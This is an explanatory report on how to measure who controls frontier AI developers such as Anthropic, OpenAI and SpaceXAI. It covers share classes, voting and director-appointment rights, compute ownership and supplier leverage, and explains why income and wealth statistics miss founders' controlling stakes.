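# Measuring who controls frontier AI when income data hides ownership

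## What control of an AI developer consists of

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Controlling such a company means being able to decide what it builds, releases or stops, or to block such a decision. Regulators, investors and the public want to know who has that control so they can hold the right people to account for what the models do. Many also want to know whether a few people could end up deciding for the whole field.

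In a corner shop, one person takes the profits, makes the decisions and signs the lease. At the large AI companies, different people often hold these roles, sometimes by design. Asking who owns the company is therefore not enough to measure control, and a measurer has to find out who holds each role.

### The main developers and their legal forms

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, covers five of the world's top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These five probably had the most compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) in 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The researchers also chose them because they knew the American industry best. The leading Chinese labs have less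 compute but compete globally on capability.

How close a company must be to count as "at or near" the top is a judgement call. In October 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai had the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on an index of cyber capabilities in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The revenue gap is much larger, with China's six leading AI firms earning about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Accepting a lag of half a year would add some Chinese companies to the five American ones counted as frontier developers, which would make the field look less concentrated.

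| Developer | Legal form as of December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Listed company, on Nasdaq since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private company under a nonprofit foundation, with a listing planned |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google, whose parent Alphabet is a listed company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Unit of Meta, a listed company |
| SpaceXAI | Unit of SpaceX, which filed in 2026 to list on Nasdaq |
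| Leading Chinese developers | Chinese companies; Alibaba, for example, is a listed group that develops AI alongside its other businesses |

A developer's legal form determines which records a measurer can read. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, ABC News reported in June (*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief told staff to expect the listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have no outside shareholders of their own, so whoever controls the parent company controls the lab, and a measurer has to examine the parent instead. The same is true of SpaceXAI, because SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026.

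Anthropic and OpenAI are also both public benefit corporations, an American legal form that requires a company's directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The form does not determine who chooses those directors.

### Five things people call ownership

Economic rights are a shareholder's claim on a company's profits and value, and they may come with or without votes. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, after a reorganisation in October 2025. When OpenAI gains value, Microsoft therefore gains in proportion.

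Votes are a separate matter because a company can issue several share classes. A share class is a group of shares with its own votes, economic rights and rules for conversion into other shares. SpaceX has one class with a single vote per share and another with ten, and Musk expected to hold about 82.4% of all votes after the public offering, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). (That was a preliminary figure, which assumed an offering of the planned size.)

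The right to appoint directors can also exist apart from shareholdings. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, so whoever appoints them has power over the management below them. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, had 26% of OpenAI Group after the reorganisation, slightly less than Microsoft, yet it appoints every director and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting and governance rights that only the Foundation holds. OpenAI describes all the equity holders as owning the same type of stock, so a measurer who worked only from a list of shareholdings would miss these rights and rank Microsoft first.

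The fourth source of control is command of compute and other inputs. A developer without chips cannot train models, and Epoch AI's *AI chip owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which owns a direct rival, under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

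Some outsiders have legal power over a developer without owning shares in it or supplying it with anything. In most cases, the outsider is a government. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a memorandum between California's attorney general and OpenAI that lets a safety committee of the nonprofit halt the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar terms and also barred OpenAI Group's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

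### How the five come apart at Anthropic

When it went public, Anthropic issued one share of a special class to a company that its seven co-founders had formed. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It has no economic rights, so any wealth the founders have in Anthropic comes from other shares.

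Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but all of their stock belongs to a class with no ordinary vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, calculated from the final prospectus that they hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offering price.

Ranking Anthropic's shareholders by the value of their stakes would put Amazon and Google near the top but leave out the founders' special share, which has no claim on any value. Ranking them by votes would include the founders but put Amazon and Google at zero. Neither ranking would include the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' majority of the general vote decides only the other three.

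Official labels don't settle who controls a company. Anthropic and SpaceX both expected to count as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which means that one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. SpaceX is controlled in the ordinary sense too, since Musk has enough votes to elect the whole board. At Anthropic, the holder of the majority elects only a minority of the board.

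Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic, but they may still have influence over it. Both rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models, and sell competing models of their own. Anthropic acknowledges the conflict in its filing, which Lichtenberg quotes as saying that its big cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Suppliers' contracts also cover matters such as when Anthropic can draw on promised finance and what happens if it does not pay its rent. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but having a right is not evidence that anyone has used it to put pressure on the company. A measurer should record the right and leave the column for its use blank until there is evidence of use.

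### One company or the whole field

Control within a company and concentration across companies can change independently. Musk's 82% share of the SpaceX vote would be the same whether SpaceXAI had two serious rivals or fifty. Concentration is how few people or companies hold the decisive positions across all developers. It could rise even while each developer's shares became more widely held, for example if all the developers came to depend on one supplier.

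Google shows why both control of developers and ownership of compute need measuring. A table of who controls which developer would list Google once, for Google DeepMind, and would considerably understate its position. Google also has a large stake in Anthropic, though with no ordinary vote. It owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. (Researchers convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add them up.) The five American hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, together own over 70% of the total: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

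Counting the users of chips instead of their owners changes the result again. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Even Google DeepMind probably used slightly less than half of Google's compute. The estimates are rough, but not rough enough to account for the gap between ownership and use. Any claim that AI compute is concentrated therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the companies that own the chips or the developers that run models on them.

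### The power to start and the power to block

Some holders of control can make a developer do something, such as train or release a model, while others can only prevent it. OpenAI has both kinds. Under its safety rules, an internal group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit's safety committee can then halt the release, even if the model has met the company's thresholds, but the terms that Stokel-Walker describes don't give the committee the power to order a release.

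Suppliers mostly have the power to block, or at least delay. A cloud company that refused to provide more chips could slow Anthropic down but could not instruct it to train a particular model. A holder of more than half the votes has more power, because it can both pass and defeat ordinary resolutions.

Shareholders, though, rarely vote on anything as specific as a model. They elect directors, who appoint the executives who run the company. Stokel-Walker could not tell from Anthropic's prospectus who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement that the decision go to the board. A measure built from votes can therefore identify who chooses the decision-makers, but it may not identify the decision-makers themselves.

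A formal power can also fail when someone tries to use it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it had every legal right to do. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving. Neither the employees nor the investors had any right to appoint OpenAI's directors, but the employees could withhold their labour, which a developer needs as much as it needs chips, and that was enough to undo the board's decision.

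Researchers do better to keep two lists for each company, one of the parties that can initiate actions and one of those that can block them. Combining the lists would make a company with one decision-maker and five parties that can block its decisions look as if six parties shared control.

### The order of work

The work begins with income and wealth statistics, mainly because that is where most people would look first. It then goes through the five sources of control, starting with shares, since nobody can add up a person's votes without knowing which holdings are that person's. Gaps in disclosure come before any combined figure so that the uncertainty goes into the total. Each step answers a question of its own:

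1. Check the income and wealth statistics. How much of a controlling position ever appears in them?
2. Trace the shares through funds and holding companies. Who holds the economic rights in the end?
3. Work out the votes and the board seats. Who can carry a shareholder vote, and who picks the directors?
4. Count the chips. Who owns the compute, and who uses it?
5. Measure dependence on suppliers of cloud capacity, chips and finance. Who could stop or slow a developer by withdrawing?
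6. Record the powers of governments. Which authorities can give a developer orders, or forbid it to act?
7. Compare what companies must disclose with what they keep private. How wrong could the answers so far be?
8. Combine the results across developers. How few hands hold control of the field?
9. Choose signs to watch. Which changes would appear while there is still time to check the concentration of control?
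10. Test the figures against their weakest inputs. Which conclusions survive?

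## Why income and wealth statistics do not show who is in control

Elon Musk's total pay from SpaceX in 2025 was $54,080, according to the executive compensation section of the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). He received no shares or options from SpaceX that year. His salary had not changed since 2019, and until the company moved to Texas in 2024, it followed California's minimum for salaried employees who get no overtime. The same table lists $85.8 million for SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, nearly 1,600 times as much as Musk, and $9.8 million for its finance chief, Bret Johnsen.

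Ranking the three by pay would put Musk last, although he holds most of the votes. SpaceX says he generally gets no annual share awards because he already owns so much of the company. His low pay is partly a result of his ownership, so a search for high earners could easily miss him.

### What the statistics count as income

American tax returns cover wages, interest, dividends, profits that some kinds of business pass to their owners, and gains on assets the taxpayer has sold. A founder whose shares pay no dividend, and who sells none, reports only a salary. The rise in the shares' value is an accrued, or unrealised, gain, which goes on a tax return only after a sale. Fortune (2026) reported that such gains make up more than 80% of the wealth of California's billionaires.

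Household surveys have much the same gap, because they mostly ask people about money they have received. *Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter, 2024) compares the main sources with national income, the total that a country's workers and owners of capital earn from production in a year. Tax returns account for only about 60% of it. The Census Bureau's measure covers about 64%, on a comparison that allows for cash benefits, and the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances covers about 70%.

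National income includes retained earnings, the profits a company keeps after tax instead of paying out as dividends. Researchers who divide national income among individuals assign these profits to shareholders, even though the shareholders have received no cash. Personal income, a narrower official series, excludes these profits. But national accountants don't count a rise in share price as income, because a price rise isn't production. If a founder's company makes little profit but its shares have multiplied in value, that rule excludes nearly all of the founder's gain.

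Borrowing lets a founder spend without having any income. A loan brings in cash and a debt of the same size, so the borrower is no richer and owes no income tax on it. Fortune describes billionaires who take token salaries, or none, and live on cheap loans secured by their shares. According to SpaceX's registration statement, 237,530 of Musk's shares in the company were security for his personal debts on 1 May 2026. They were worth about $10 million at the company's October 2025 valuation, a trivial part of his several billion shares. The count doesn't cover loans secured on anything else, such as his Tesla stock.

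SpaceX's charter gives Musk a reason not to sell or pledge most of his stake, because a share with ten votes generally turns into a share with one vote when its owner does either. A sale would put the gain on a tax return, but it would also reduce his votes. Under rules like these, a founder who wants to stay in control will tend to report less income than one who is cashing out.

### One founder's year on three measures

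Economists have long had a broader definition of income, named after Robert Haig and Henry Simons. Haig-Simons income is what a person consumes plus the change in that person's net worth (assets minus debts) over the period:

Haig-Simons income = consumption + change in net worth

Someone whose shares rise by $1 million could spend that amount and still end the year as rich as they began it, so the gain counts as income. Roth and Bezemer (2026), in *How Invisible Capital Gains Drive Extreme U.S Wealth Concentration*, use a method that is easier to apply, calculating total income before tax by adding accrued gains to ordinary household income.

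The same method works for Musk's 2025. SpaceX valued its shares at $37.00 on 10 May and at $42.40 on 20 October, a rise of $5.40. In May 2026, Musk's revocable trust (one whose assets its creator can take back) held 3.79 billion ten-vote shares. If it held the same number in 2025, the gain between the two dates was:

3.79 billion shares × $5.40 = about $20.5 billion

| Measure | What it counts | Musk's income from SpaceX in 2025 |
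| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxable income | Salary, if he sold no shares | $54,080 |
| National-accounts income | Salary plus his part of any retained profit | $54,080, plus $400 million for every $1 billion retained |
| Haig-Simons income | Salary plus accrued gain | About $20.5 billion |

The middle row assumes a 40% stake, a round number chosen for the example. If SpaceX made a loss, Musk's share of the loss would bring the figure below his salary. The last row has no separate entry for retained profit because the share valuation already reflects it.

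The $20.5 billion figure is a rough estimate. It covers a single trust over a little more than five months, and it leaves out Musk's one-vote shares and his options. It also uses share numbers from after SpaceX's merger with xAI. But it is about 378,000 times the salary, and no plausible correction would make the two amounts similar.

Musk could also choose when some of his income would appear. At the end of 2025 he could have exercised options on 344 million shares at $8.40 each. At the October valuation, that would have produced a gain of about $11.7 billion, which would normally count as taxable pay, but he exercised none. Shotwell exercised options on 1.7 million shares that year and realised $44.8 million. Income statistics would therefore include her gain but not his much larger one.

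### The argument over the top 1%

Economists have disputed for years how much American income goes to the top 1%. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find a high and sharply rising share, while Gerald Auten and David Splinter find a lower one that has risen much less. The latest reply is Piketty, Saez and Zucman's *Income Inequality in the United States* (2026). The after-tax shares for 2019 below come from Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe's outside guide to the dispute, *Measuring Income Inequality*.

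| Top 1% share of national income | Piketty and colleagues | Auten and Splinter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before tax, 2019 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| Before tax, rise since 1979 | About 8.2 points | 4.4 points |
| After tax and benefits, 2019 | 15% | 9% |
| After tax and benefits, rise since 1979 | 6.6 points | 1.4 points |

Both teams accept that the income people report on tax returns has become far more concentrated. They disagree about the rest, roughly 40% of national income, and about how much changes in tax law distort the reported part.

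Auten and Splinter stress the 1986 tax reform, which cut the top personal rate from 50% to 28%, below the corporate rate. Many owners moved their businesses into legal forms whose profits appear on personal returns, and the newly visible income looked like a jump in inequality. A third of the rise in the top 1% share of reported income between 1962 and 2019 occurred in the years just before and after the reform. They also correct for marriage rates, which fell mostly among people with lower and middle incomes. Fewer marriages mean more separate tax returns, so the top 1% of returns includes more high-income households than it used to.

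In the reply, Piketty and colleagues trace about three-quarters of the disagreement to eight kinds of income. The effect of each is its share of national income multiplied by the difference between the two teams' estimates of how much of it the top 1% receive. The largest is the profit that partnerships shield from tax by deducting more for depreciation than their assets lose in value, which came to 2.2% of national income in 2019. Piketty and colleagues assign 65% of it to the top 1%, while Auten and Splinter assign them 11%. Multiplying that 54-point difference by 2.2% gives 1.2 of the 5.2 percentage points separating the two estimates of the top 1%'s income share.

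The reply is convincing on that item. Auten and Splinter's method assigns most of the shielded profit to sole proprietors, a group that includes ride-share drivers and small shopkeepers. Yet sole proprietors as a group deducted slightly less than their assets lost in value, so they had no shielded profit. Even under the other assumptions Piketty and colleagues tried, at least 55% of it went to the top 1%. Other items are matters of definition that evidence can't settle, such as whether to divide half of all spending on defence, police and roads equally among the population.

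Retained earnings are the most relevant of the eight to control. Auten and Splinter assign three-quarters of the retained earnings on directly held shares in proportion to dividends, and the rest in proportion to gains from sales. In 2019 Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg received no dividends from their companies and sold very little stock, so this method assigns them almost none of the retained earnings. Their stakes entitled them to about $16 billion of pre-tax profit that year. Piketty and colleagues capture this profit by adding the wealth of the 400 richest Americans from the *Forbes* list, although they accept that people can legitimately disagree about how to divide retained earnings.

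Brin, Page and Zuckerberg co-founded the parent companies of two of today's frontier developers, so leaving them out would ruin a study of control. The omission hardly affects the inequality dispute, because the $16 billion was 0.1% of national income and the whole disagreement over retained earnings changes the top 1% share by 0.2 points. The top 1% includes more than two million adults, whose combined income can rise or fall without any change in who runs Google or Meta. Neither team's series includes accrued gains, because both start from national income.

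An annual ranking is also of limited use for identifying lasting power. Splinter and Larrimore (2026) found in *Income Mobility of the Top One Percent* that a third of the people in the top 1% leave it after one year and two-thirds after ten. Someone who sells a company can enter the group only for the year they give up control, while a founder who never sells may not enter it at all.

### Income with accrued gains included

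Roth and Bezemer have built the missing series for the United States as a whole. They start with household income from the national accounts for 1960 to 2023, add the yearly gains on what households own, and subtract taxes and spending. The result should equal the change in household wealth. After 64 years of running totals, their figure for household assets is within 0.7% of the Federal Reserve's.

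Ordinary saving explains little of household wealth. If households had only the money they saved out of income as national accountants define it, their net worth in 2023 would have been $29 trillion instead of $155 trillion. Of the gains that accrued over the period, 82% were never realized through a sale and reported. That figure covers gains on houses as well as shares, so it doesn't measure founders' fortunes, but it shows how little of the growth in wealth appears on tax returns.

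Roth and Bezemer also break down the totals by income group from 2000 onwards. The income of the top fifth of households rose 146% between 2000 and 2023 on the ordinary measure, and 350% with accrued gains included. For everyone else, it rose 152% and 230%. The top fifth therefore appears to have done slightly worse than the rest on the ordinary measure, even though it received 91% of the wealth that households added once accrued gains are counted.

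These divisions are less reliable than the national totals, and Roth and Bezemer call them prototypes. The divisions assign gains by how much each group owns of just two broad classes of asset, financial and non-financial, so a dollar in a fast-growing AI company is assigned the same gain as a dollar in a bond fund. They also group people by ordinary income. On his SpaceX salary alone, Musk would fall outside the top fifth, so his gains would count towards the bottom 80%.

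Adding accrued gains fixes the largest error in the income statistics, but the corrected figures still describe groups of tens of millions of households and contain no names of people or companies.

### What wealth data add

Wealth statistics show ownership better than income statistics do, because they include shares whether or not the owner sells them. In the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth, which Roth and Bezemer use, the top fifth of households by income owned 85% of corporate shares. The Federal Reserve also breaks the accounts down by wealth, age, generation, education and race, but not by which companies' shares households own. The figures would therefore be the same if the top fifth sold all its Alphabet shares and bought supermarket shares of equal value.

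The accounts draw on the Survey of Consumer Finances, with estimates for the years between surveys. By design, the survey leaves out everyone on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. This makes little difference to a study of typical families, but the people on the list are among the most likely to have a large personal stake in a frontier developer, so researchers have to add them from another source.

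Researchers can estimate wealth without a survey by working backwards from the income on tax returns. Equitable Growth's *Defining top wealth and income thresholds for U.S. tax policy design* gives the example of someone who reports $200 of interest when bonds pay 5%, which implies $4,000 of bonds. At 10%, the same interest would imply only $2,000, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate, and economists disagree about whether the rich earn higher returns than other people. If a founder's shares pay no dividend, this method values them at zero whatever the rate.

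Lists of named people come closest to the data needed to measure control. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes 400 to their personal, business, estate and gift tax returns for 2010 to 2020. It estimated that the group paid 24% of its economic income in tax in 2018 to 2020, compared with 30% for the population and 45% for the people with the highest earnings from work. A large part of the reason was that the group's taxable income was low relative to its economic income.

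The AI boom has since widened the gap between wealth and taxable income. The wealth of California's billionaires grew by 144% from 2023 to 2025 and now exceeds $2 trillion, according to *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026). They pay about 0.2% of that wealth in state income tax each year. Saez gave unpaid advice on a proposed California tax on billionaires, but the estimates use only public data that others can check.

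Private companies make wealth lists less certain. For a listed company, Forbes can multiply the stakes that insiders disclose by the market price. SpaceX had no market price in 2025, and its share values of $37.00 and $42.40 came from outside valuers whom it used to set the terms of employees' options. An error of one dollar a share would change the total for Musk's trust by $3.8 billion. The valuations were also for non-voting shares, but the calculation of Musk's gain applied them to shares with ten votes each because the filing does not price the votes separately.

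### Company profits mislead too

Company profits can include gains from investing in an AI developer without showing who controls it. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in one quarter of 2026. Accounting rules require companies to record such gains when an investment rises in value, even if they have sold nothing, so company profit can be closer to Haig-Simons income than a person's taxable income is. The gain greatly increased Amazon's reported profit for the quarter, but it gave Amazon no new power over Anthropic, where its shares carry no ordinary vote.

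Anthropic's accounts showed a loss of about $80 billion, largely because it revalued its notes. Notes are a form of debt. If their holders can exchange them for shares, the debt grows as the shares become more valuable, and the company has to record the increase as a loss. Such a loss can therefore be a sign that investors value the company more highly. A reader who took it at face value would think that one of the most valuable AI developers in the world was close to ruin.

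National accountants would remove both entries because neither came from producing anything. Removing them gives a better picture of the two businesses, but it also removes the only sign in their profits of how much Anthropic's value had changed.

### Values without votes

Even if a government knew the exact market value of everything each person and company owned, its records would not show who holds the votes. The Anthropic founders' special share, for example, would be listed at or near zero.

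A shareholder can also gain votes long before gaining any wealth. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion restricted shares that he can vote immediately. He will own them outright only if the company reaches a series of market values and sets up a colony of at least a million people on Mars, so a careful valuer might decide they are worth very little.

Income data are still the right source for other questions, such as who pays tax, how living standards are changing, and whether the gains from AI are reaching workers. They can also help identify owners. Dividends and partnership profits on a personal return show that the taxpayer owns part of a business, and about 70% of partnership income can be traced to individuals this way. A large realised gain suggests that someone has sold shares, so it is worth checking whether the sale also transferred their votes.

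The United States has no general record that links companies to their owners. Piketty and colleagues say the most important improvement to the data would be a complete shareholder register connecting every American business to its ultimate owners. Researchers in France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway already use official data that link firms to their owners. Anyone measuring control of American AI developers has to build those links one company at a time.

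## Tracing the shares to their final owners

On the day Anthropic listed, Amazon's stake in it was 14.6%, 19.2% or 23.6%, depending on which shares were counted. All three figures are correct. An ownership table lists a company's holders and the percentage each one owns, and most of the work in building one is deciding which shares to count and then counting them the same way for every holder.

### Building the table

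1. Fix the legal entity and the date. "Anthropic" has to mean Anthropic, PBC, the Delaware company that issued the shares. A date just before a large share sale can give quite different percentages from a date just after it.
2. List the share classes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, but only Class A and Class N have economic rights. The other three exist for their votes and belong in a separate table.
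3. Choose a share count. Outstanding shares are the ones that exist now. A fully diluted count adds those the company may have to issue later, mainly for staff options, unvested share awards and convertible notes.
4. Add what converts. If a holder's notes or options count as shares, the new shares go into both the holder's total and the company's.
5. Trace each holder upwards until the chain reaches a person, a government, a nonprofit (which has no owners) or a company with no dominant shareholder.

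With all its notes converted, Amazon would have about 3.48 billion Anthropic shares. The conversion would also raise the company's total to 14.77 billion shares, so Amazon's stake would be 23.6%. An easy mistake in step 4 is to divide by the 13.22 billion shares outstanding before the conversion, which gives 26.4% and overstates the stake.

Copying the list of principal holders from a prospectus is also risky. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing Anthropic's filings with its partners', points out that Anthropic's list leaves out Amazon and Google, the two largest outside owners, because it covers only holders of voting securities. Both companies appear elsewhere in the document.

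The people on the list need checking too, because American securities law treats anyone who can vote or sell a share as its beneficial owner. The October filing listed 245 million shares under Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he no longer owned 4.6 million of them, which belonged to charitable funds that had given him their votes. Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since it began and is often called a co-founder, isn't on the list, so the size of his stake is unknown.

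### From a direct holder to a final owner

Look-through ownership is a stake traced through intermediate companies and funds by multiplying the percentages along the chain. A person who owns 40% of a holding company that owns 30% of a developer has a look-through stake of 12%. Someone with more than one route to the developer adds up the results:

Look-through stake = sum, over all chains, of (first link × second link × … × last link)

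Multiplying the stakes along the chain is the right calculation for economic rights. If the developer pays out $100 and the holding company passes on everything it receives, a person with a 12% look-through stake gets $12. But the same calculation can be badly wrong for control. Suppose someone owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of a developer, with one vote per share throughout. Their look-through stake is only 13%, but they can win an ordinary vote at every level and so decide who runs the developer. Adding more majority-owned companies to the chain would shrink that stake further without reducing their control.

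*Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1999), a study of large companies in 27 wealthy economies, dealt with this problem by tracing votes instead of economic rights. It credited the owner at the top of a chain with all the votes that the last company in the chain held in the target, provided that the owner controlled every company in between. It usually treated 20% of the votes as enough for control. Later researchers turned the idea into the "weakest link" rule, which gives the final owner the smallest voting percentage anywhere along the chain (51% in the example above).

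The two rules can give very different figures for Elon Musk's position at SpaceXAI, which SpaceX wholly owns. If Musk owns 40% of SpaceX, the round number used earlier, his look-through stake in SpaceXAI is also 40%. Under the weakest-link rule, his figure is 82.4%, his expected share of SpaceX's votes.

The weakest-link rule also has faults. A holder with 21% of the votes passes the 20% test even when somebody else has 60%. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. When La Porta and colleagues lowered it to 10%, the proportion of large companies with no controlling owner fell from 36% to 24%. An ownership table therefore needs one column for economic rights, calculated by multiplication, and another for votes, calculated by the weakest-link rule, with the threshold stated beside it.

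### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's final prospectus, published on 19 November 2026, has enough share counts for a nearly complete table. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compiles most of them. After the public offering and a private sale to seven suppliers, 13.22 billion shares were outstanding. Anthropic could have to issue more under its staff plans, notes and other commitments, which would bring the total to 18.14 billion, or 37% more. The difference between these totals is why some headlines valued the company at $1.1 trillion and others at $1.5 trillion at the same share price.

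| Holder | Shares (millions) | Of shares outstanding | On the widest count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 1,936 (3,484 with all its notes) | 14.6% | 19.2% |
| Google | 1,775 | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Seven co-founders | about 1,662 | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| Buyers in the public offering | about 980 | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| Six other suppliers, from the private sale | 193 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
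| Everyone else | about 5,830 | 44.1% | 50.7% |

The co-founders' row shows their holdings in the October filing minus the 23.6 million shares they sold in the offering. It slightly overstates what they own today because the filing includes options and share awards due within 60 days. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives each founder between 237 million and 241 million shares after the offering. That range appears inconsistent with the October figure of 231.8 million for one of them, Sam McCandlish, but the discrepancy changes the group's total by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

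The last row covers the remaining shares and is the largest. It includes staff and more than 400 venture investors, none of which owns more than 5%. Lightspeed, which led a $3.5 billion funding round in 2025, has less than 2%. Many of these holders are funds investing other people's money, so the final owners are the funds' clients, whose names are rarely public. Almost half of Anthropic therefore can't be traced to specific people. No single holder in that group is likely to matter much for control, but one wealthy client could have money in several of the funds without it showing in the table.

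Both percentage columns were slightly out of date within a day. The underwriters used their option to buy extra shares, which raised the offering from $81.3 billion to about $93.5 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. At $83 a share, that is about 147 million more shares. The extra shares reduce Amazon to 14.5% and Google to 13.3%.

The Public Benefit Fund's shares in Anthropic belong to a wholly owned Anthropic subsidiary, so tracing them upwards leads back to Anthropic and, through it, to all the other shareholders. Accountants don't treat these shares as outstanding, and without them Amazon has 15.7% and Google 14.3%. However, the fund exists to give money away, and any shares it transferred would gain an outside owner. It is therefore better to keep the fund in its own row, with a note that nobody outside Anthropic owns these shares yet.

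### Behind Amazon's stake

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has owned between 8% and 10% of Amazon in recent years. Taking 9% as a round figure, his look-through stake in Anthropic is:

9% × 14.6% = about 1.3%

Through Amazon, Jeff Bezos has an economic interest in Anthropic equivalent to roughly 174 million shares, worth about $14.5 billion at the offering price, though he would not appear on a list of Anthropic's shareholders. Each of Anthropic's co-founders has around 240 million shares. If Amazon's remaining notes converted, Bezos's interest would rise to the equivalent of about 314 million shares, more than any co-founder's.

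None of this gives him a say at Anthropic. Amazon's shares there have no ordinary vote, so the weakest link in the chain is zero. His 9% of Amazon would also fail both the 20% and 10% tests. Most of the other 91% belongs to investors with much smaller stakes and to index funds, which usually own Anthropic's rivals as well.

### How a 12% cap allowed a 14.6% stake

When Anthropic published the contracts behind its filing in October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake was capped at 12%. A month later, the prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6%. Amazon had the right to waive the cap but had chosen not to, so a waiver doesn't explain the difference.

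Part of the explanation is that the cap limits only the conversion of notes, not Amazon's total ownership. Amazon invested partly through preferred stock, which became ordinary non-voting shares at the listing, and partly through notes that convert into a fixed total of 1.84 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that notes for only 293 million of those shares converted at the listing. Amazon keeps the rest as "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic repays in cash any notes left at maturity.

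That can't be the whole explanation, though. Subtracting the 293 million from Amazon's total leaves 1.64 billion shares from the preferred stock, or 12.4% of the shares outstanding. If the contract measured the cap against outstanding shares, Amazon would have been over it already and no notes could have converted. The cap must therefore use a larger share count. If Amazon converted exactly as many notes as it could, the count would be:

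1.936 billion ÷ 12% = about 16.1 billion shares

The widest count without the rollover notes is about 16.6 billion, close enough that the contract probably includes staff options and awards. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the contract's definition could differ in detail. It would explain how Amazon can hold both 14.6% and 12%, since the percentages are of different totals.

It also means the table needs regular updating, because whenever Anthropic issues shares to others, it makes room under the cap, and Amazon can convert more notes without spending anything. The first quarter-end after the listing is 31 December 2026. Google also has a cap, at 14.99%, and its purchase agreement provided for fewer shares, with a note for the balance, if the full purchase would have taken it past an ownership limit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google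 at 13.7%* (2026).

### Testing the estimates against the filing

Before the filing, outsiders had to estimate these stakes from what Amazon and Google disclosed. In June, Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens and Google's at roughly 14%, drawing the Google figure from court documents. The listing let outsiders check both figures.

Google's figure was very accurate. Excluding its purchase in the private sale, Google had 1.65 billion shares, about 13.8% of the total before Anthropic sold any new ones. The prospectus figure is lower because the new shares diluted Google's stake by more than its own purchase added.

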